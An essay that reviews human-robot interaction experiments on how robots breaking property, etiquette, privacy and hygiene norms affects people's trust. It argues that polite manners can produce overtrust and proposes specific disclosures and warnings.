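*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023), from the University of Waterloo in Canada, is the most direct test of whether a robot loses trust by breaking norms. Sixty people, aged 24 on average, each competed in a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The player and the robot took five turns each at finding household objects, and players believed they would earn $2 for every object they found.

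The robot behaved well throughout for half of the players and broke a norm on each of its last four turns for the other half. The table lists these breaches in order and shows how the 30 players reacted. They rated each breach from 1 to 7 for severity and for how much it bothered them.

| What the robot did | Kind of norm | Players who noticed | Severity clearly above the midpoint | Average bother above the midpoint |
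|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rammed boxes marked "Fragile" | Property | 100% | No | No |
| Used half of the player's turn | Etiquette | 93% | No | Yes |
| Made a loud noise in a shared laboratory | Etiquette | 93% | Yes | No |
| Took a cup from the player's tray | Property | 100% | Yes | Yes |

Afterwards, players who had met the badly behaved robot were less willing to rely on it in future, averaging 12.6 on a scale from 5 to 25, compared with 14.7 for the other group. They also enjoyed the game less and felt more discomfort. The groups differed by about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary) in trust, 0.5 in enjoyment and 0.8 in discomfort. Both groups gave the robot almost identical ratings for warmth, and those who had met the badly behaved one rated it only slightly less competent, a difference that could be due to chance.

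The result for trust is fragile because its p-value was 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and trust was one of six questionnaire outcomes. After a standard correction for six comparisons, only the difference in discomfort between the groups would remain significant.

The breaches also changed who won. The well-behaved robot could find at most three of its five objects, so players usually beat it, but the badly behaved robot often won by a single object after stealing the cup. Some players may have rated it lower because it beat them and, they thought, cost them $2. The result still has some value, since people usually do lose something when somebody breaks a property norm, but it is hard to say how much of the lost trust was due to the breach and how much to losing the game and the money.

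Sensors on the players' hands produced usable data for only 25 people. During each breach, players showed more frequent jumps in skin conductance, a sign of sweating, than they had while sitting and reading. Players with the well-behaved robot showed no such increase. The jumps indicate arousal, which isn't necessarily distrust. On video, the players who saw breaches showed more anger and surprise than the others, but also more amusement, and one found it funny how the robot knocked a box aside.

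### Keeping the manager's secret

In *Service robots and artificial morality*, Söderlund (2023) studied privacy by showing videos to 347 people online. In the videos, an employee asks an office robot what his manager has been saying about him. In one version, the robot refuses and says it wouldn't be right to tell him. In another, it passes on the manager's insults, and in the third, it passes on his praise.

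Viewers gave the discreet robot an average overall rating of 6.68 on a scale from 1 to 10. The robot that passed on insults got 5.27, and even the one that passed on praise got only 5.59.

Söderlund measured how good, likeable and pleasant viewers found the robot, but didn't measure trust. Viewers also thought the discreet robot was better at telling right from wrong, which is closer to trust in its intentions. But the discreet robot had just said that telling the employee would be wrong, so part of the difference may come from that statement rather than from its discretion.

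In all three videos, the robot, which has been in the office for six months, also mentions that it stores everyone's conversations in a cloud and can access them at any time. Viewers gave one robot the best rating for keeping a secret, but it had recorded its colleagues as thoroughly as the other two and arguably should never have heard the secret.

### Orange juice in the plant pot

Both of those studies relied on what people said, but *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) also observed what people did. Forty people visited the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, where a home companion robot either worked correctly or was clearly faulty. The robot then made unusual requests, asking people to water a pot plant with orange juice, put unopened letters in the bin and log in to a password-protected laptop (University of Hertfordshire, *With robot helpers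 entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*).

People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as likely as the others to do what it asked. The university puts overall compliance at 89.4%, which probably covers several requests to each person, since it isn't an exact share of 40 people. Whether people could undo the effects of a request significantly affected whether they complied.

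This matters for norms because the robot asked people to break them. A robot that never touches anyone's letters can still get them thrown away by politely asking someone who complies without thinking about the request.

People may do what a robot asks for reasons other than trust. In *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI* (2015), Salem and Dautenhahn report that several participants had complied "because it was an experiment". A few said they had acted automatically, absorbed by the novelty. Others may have seen the robot as an extension of the researchers and assumed the researchers wouldn't let anything terrible happen. One participant did express something like trust, and expected a robot always to give the right answer.

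The best-known evidence of overtrust made trusting robots seem more dangerous. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it do this badly. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left the way they had come in. They were in a university building and might have guessed that the fire was part of the study, but it is still worrying that the robot's obvious mistakes a few minutes earlier made no difference to whether people followed it.

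People don't always defer to robots. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes research in which people resisted a robot's influence when the researchers presented it as the one in charge. A household robot might therefore have more influence as a helpful assistant than as a boss, and most makers want to sell assistants.

### Attentive and wrong

None of these experiments separates good manners from doing the job well. Across many studies, performance seems to matter most for trust, with a friendly manner not far behind. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis in which trust had a correlation of 0.60 with a robot's reliability and 0.45 with its warmth. Squaring these figures shows that 36% of the variation in trust is associated with reliability and 20% with warmth. But correlations don't show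 which came first, and people who already trust a robot may find it warmer.

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), Manor, Cohen and colleagues tested what happens when a robot's competence and attentiveness conflict. Eighty students each searched an outdoor area with a robot dog for cubes that would help them crack a code. A hidden operator controlled the dog, which was either good or bad at finding the right cubes. It also either ignored the student or paid attention by following along, doing a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube and hanging its head when the cube was useless.

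The students then solved nine reasoning puzzles. The dog recommended an answer to each, and five of its answers were wrong. Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog chose its wrong answers about as often as students who had worked with a competent one. Students who had worked with an incompetent, inattentive dog chose its wrong answers less often. Students' ratings of their trust in the dog's abilities followed the same pattern. One student said the dog "made me feel that I could count on it".

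This is the clearest evidence that a considerate manner can hide incompetence, but the effect on behaviour was modest. The combination of competence and attention explained roughly 6% of the variation in how often students followed the wrong advice, compared with about 15% for their ratings, and the key comparison for behaviour only just reached significance. A happy dance is also closer to flattery than to etiquette.

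Heron and Lau found something similar with an autonomous robot that helped people solve a mystery about a missing robot. A plain version only answered questions and checked in briefly after silences, while a responsive version also offered encouragement, acknowledged frustration and suggested how to proceed. Among the 24 people whose speech the robot could follow well enough, trust averaged 67 out of 100 for the responsive version and 39 for the plain one. Yet people solved about as much of the task with either version (66% and 60%).

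When the researchers included five more sessions in which speech recognition had failed, and adjusted for people's attitudes to robots and English fluency, the estimated gain in trust was only 7 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 2 to a gain of 17. Some of the extra trust may also have been justified, because the responsive robot gave useful guidance in 84% of exchanges and the plain one in 68%.

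*Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, a paper about robots that carry out the wrong action, rejects in its title the idea that charm makes up for failure. Ruo and colleagues cite a study of service quality in which customers put assurance and reliability first and cared less about empathy. This doesn't conflict with what the students did, because customers may want reliability most and still respond to attention when they get it.

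### Liking a robot that gets things wrong

People may prefer a robot that makes mistakes. Mirnig and colleagues (2017) programmed errors into a small humanoid robot that asked people questions and gave them Lego building tasks. Participants liked the faulty robot significantly better than the flawless one, according to the workshop report *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*.

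However, people can like a robot without trusting it to do a task well, just as they can enjoy a friend's company without relying on her cooking. The participants also had little to lose if a Lego task went wrong, and people would probably not like a robot more for putting a guest's phone in the dishwasher.

Good manners can also improve people's opinion of a robot. In eight studies with robots that helped set a table, *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* found that polite behaviour improved how people saw the interaction. The studies included young and old adults, and some used live robots instead of videos.

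Culture also affects these opinions. In *Marhaba, How May I Help You?* (2014), Salem, Ziadee and Sakr had native speakers of Arabic and English interact with a robot receptionist. The Arabic speakers saw it more positively and as more humanlike. Again, this is mainly evidence about acceptance. It doesn't show that either group would have relied on the robot more, or should have.

### Which breach costs the most trust?

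No published experiment seems to have compared how much trust a robot loses when it takes a phone, reuses a dirty knife or interrupts a story.

Lawrence's experiment comes closest to answering this for property and etiquette. Taking the cup was the only breach that players both rated as clearly severe and found bothersome on average. The two property breaches also affected players' opinion of the robot more than the noise or the stolen time did. That fits the idea that people care more about their belongings than about manners, but the robot always broke the norms in the same order, with the cup last. Players may have rated the theft most harshly because it was fresh in their minds or because they had run out of patience. They also answered the questions about trust only once, after all four breaches, so we can't tell how much each one reduced trust.

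No experiment appears to have measured trust after a robot contaminated food or used a dirty tool. The closest evidence on hygiene is about littering. Lawrence's review describes video studies of robots that dropped litter or pushed into a queue. One of these studies found that people trusted a robot less when it broke such norms. But littering is at least as much about public manners as about health.

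A robot that breaches hygiene might lose very little trust, because nobody notices. People hear a robot interrupt, and a guest soon notices if it takes her phone. But if it slices bread with a knife it used on raw chicken, somebody may fall ill a day or two later and blame another food. People living with a robot would get plenty of feedback about its manners and hardly any about its hygiene, so experience alone won't teach them how far to trust it on hygiene, where a breach can hurt them most.

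### What half an hour can't show

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Heron and Lau's sessions took about 30 minutes, and Söderlund's participants only watched a short video. A robot is still a novelty after so little exposure, and people may forgive or obey it because they are enjoying themselves. They may also be more shocked by its mistakes than they would be after a month.

The samples are narrow too. Manor and colleagues tested undergraduates, and Lawrence recruited at a university, where volunteers for a robot study tend to like technology. Strait, Briggs and Scheutz had already complained, in *Gender, more so than Age, Modulates Positive Perceptions of Language-Based Human-Robot Interactions*, that all the findings they knew of that favoured polite robots came from the usual university participants. Retired people and small children, who may spend the most time with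 a household robot, rarely appear in studies of trust.

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review, found that almost all the errors in earlier studies were technical and that only a few studies had tested violations of social norms. More have appeared since, but *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* notes that experiments on norm-following each cover a specific scenario. It therefore surveyed experts about the general effects, so its results show what experts expect rather than what happens when people use robots.

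Long studies in homes are possible. For *Robots in the Wild*, researchers gave Roomba vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 visits over six months, partly to learn what happens after the novelty wears off. But a vacuum cleaner has few opportunities to break rules of etiquette. No study of similar length seems to have tracked people's trust in a home robot that handles their food and belongings.

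Taken together, the experiments suggest that when a robot breaks norms, people feel uncomfortable and probably report trusting it less. There is much less evidence that they rely on it less.

### How good manners can mislead

If norm-following does increase trust, that may be a problem. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People at a dinner can see a robot's manners, but they usually can't see what its gripper has touched, what it records or who is controlling it.
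2. When a person is considerate in small things, that is some evidence that he will be careful in larger ones.
3. People make the same inference about robots.
4. But a robot's manners may tell us almost nothing about its other conduct, because different software, or different people, may be responsible for each.
5. So good manners make people trust robots more than they should.

The third step has some support. The students in Manor and colleagues' experiment let a robot's attentiveness in a park-like search affect how they treated its advice on abstract puzzles, a very different task. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, found that participants took what a robot said as a sign of its underlying attitudes, much as they did with a human speaker, even though humans had programmed the robot.

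The fourth step is also plausible. Without a hint, the planners that Zhao and colleagues tested left a friend's drinks alone more than half the time, but they never washed the used bowl. Someone who saw a robot using one of these planners leave the drinks alone would have been wrong to trust it to wash the dishes.

Some kinds of behaviour are better evidence than others. Suppose a host thinks there is a 50% chance that his robot is careful about hygiene. A careful robot washes a contaminated knife 99% of the time, and a careless one 50% of the time. Both say "please" 95% of the time, because their makers program every model to say it.

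Hearing "please" leaves the host's estimate at 50%, since both kinds of robot are equally likely to say it. Seeing the robot wash one contaminated knife raises the estimate to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.50), or about 66%. Seeing it wash ten in a row raises the estimate to about 99.9%, assuming the washes are independent. So following a norm is good evidence that the robot will follow that norm again, but a norm that every robot follows doesn't help people identify the careful ones.

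### Operators, cameras and sales

A robot's good manners can also hide the fact that a person is controlling it. When a 1X employee steers NEO through a home, the employee is the one being tactful, and is also watching through the robot's cameras. A guest who thinks she is alone with a machine may say or do things she wouldn't in front of a stranger.

The experiments show how easily people can be misled about who controls a robot. Lawrence's team used two hidden operators and told players that they would be alone with the robot. Manor and colleagues hid their operator inside a building. Researchers have used this method for years, and they would have little reason to if participants usually realized that a person was controlling the robot.

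Data collection raises a similar worry, since a robot has to observe people closely to be considerate. For example, it has to listen to someone's story to know when the story is over. A robot that never interrupts may therefore record more than one that does, and people will think less about its microphones if it behaves smoothly.

Finally, companies can use a robot's courtesy to sell products, and people may take bad advice as a result. For example, a robot that has been attentive all evening might recommend its maker's own dishwasher tablets, which cost twice as much as the usual ones. None of these experiments tested a sales pitch, but if students follow an attentive robot's wrong answers to puzzles, some customers will probably buy the tablets.

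*Trust in Human Robot Interaction* presents simulated social behaviour as a way to build trust, especially in changing surroundings where it is hard to ensure that a robot works flawlessly. Manor and colleagues suggest that a robot arm in a warehouse could use leaning, gaze and cheerful gestures to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. This is reasonable for a machine that is still learning, because people who give up on it after its first mistake will never benefit from its later improvement. But a worker next to a robot arm that sometimes errs ought to be wary of it, and a cheerful gesture after a near miss could get her hurt by making her less careful.

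### Should robots be ruder?

None of this is a reason to build rude robots. Rudeness is no better evidence than politeness of whether a robot can handle knives safely, and it makes people uncomfortable. It could also cause undertrust, so that a family stops using a robot that could have washed the dishes safely.

The argument also applies much less to norms of property and hygiene. Washing the knife is a large part of being trustworthy in a kitchen, so it isn't a misleading sign that a robot can be trusted there. People can be misled when they generalise from a robot's visible conduct to conduct they can't see.

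Disclosure is the obvious remedy. Söderlund suggests that robots could signal when they are recording and refuse to pass on personal information. NEO's rings of light already change colour during a remote session, but a guest who has never seen the robot won't know what the colour means. A spoken sentence would be clearer, such as "Someone from 1X is controlling me now and can see the room."

General warnings probably aren't enough to stop people from following a robot's mistakes. Manor and colleagues told every student that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, but many followed its wrong answers anyway. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped a little. In the Hertfordshire study, people could see that the robot was faulty, but this didn't reduce their compliance.

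A warning should work better if it is specific and comes when somebody can act on it. If the robot loses track of a knife, it can put the knife by the sink and say that it can't tell whether the knife is clean, so the host knows what to check. The robot could also make its limits visible, for example with a physical camera cover, or by leaving all medicines where they are and telling people that it does this.

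These measures will sometimes reduce trust, and makers may dislike them for that reason. But a maker that wants its robot to be trustworthy should accept lower trust in whatever the robot does badly. The case for respecting the guest's phone doesn't depend on winning her trust, which a happy dance might do more easily. She has a claim to keep her phone whether or not she notices that the robot respects it.

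### After the robot gets it wrong

Even a careful robot will sometimes take away a drink that a guest still wanted. It can then apologise, explain what happened, promise to do better or deny doing anything wrong. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Esterwood and Robert found that none of these responses fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations.

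People may lose patience with a robot quickly. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust rose quickly when the robot succeeded and fell sharply when it failed. When the robot responded to a failure with facial expressions and sounds, people felt better about the interaction, but this only partly restored their belief in its abilities. They became less willing to give it another task after as few as two errors. Pessimistic participants cared most about whether the robot corrected the mistake, while optimistic ones accepted a single error as normal and mostly didn't care about apologies.

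The kind of apology may matter as well. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test whether a joke works better than an ordinary apology after a minor error. They expect the advantage to shrink or reverse after a serious error. That seems likely, since a guest might welcome a joke after a robot drops a napkin, but not after it serves them peanuts they are allergic to.

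If the aim is calibrated trust, an apology shouldn't restore more trust than the robot has earned. An apology shows the guest that the robot has registered a mistake, but she also needs to know whether it will happen again. The robot should bring her a fresh glass of wine and tell her that it will ask before taking any glass that isn't empty. The host should be able to find that rule in the robot's settings. After a second mistake of the same kind, the robot should clear each glass only after somebody confirms it. The 2025 study on expressions recommends something close to this for repeated errors.

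Breaches of privacy are harder to repair. A robot can replace wine, but it can't make the host forget what it told him about a guest. Deleting the recording prevents further leaks only if no copy exists, and the guest has to take the company's word for that. If she never talks near the robot again, she may be judging its trustworthiness accurately.
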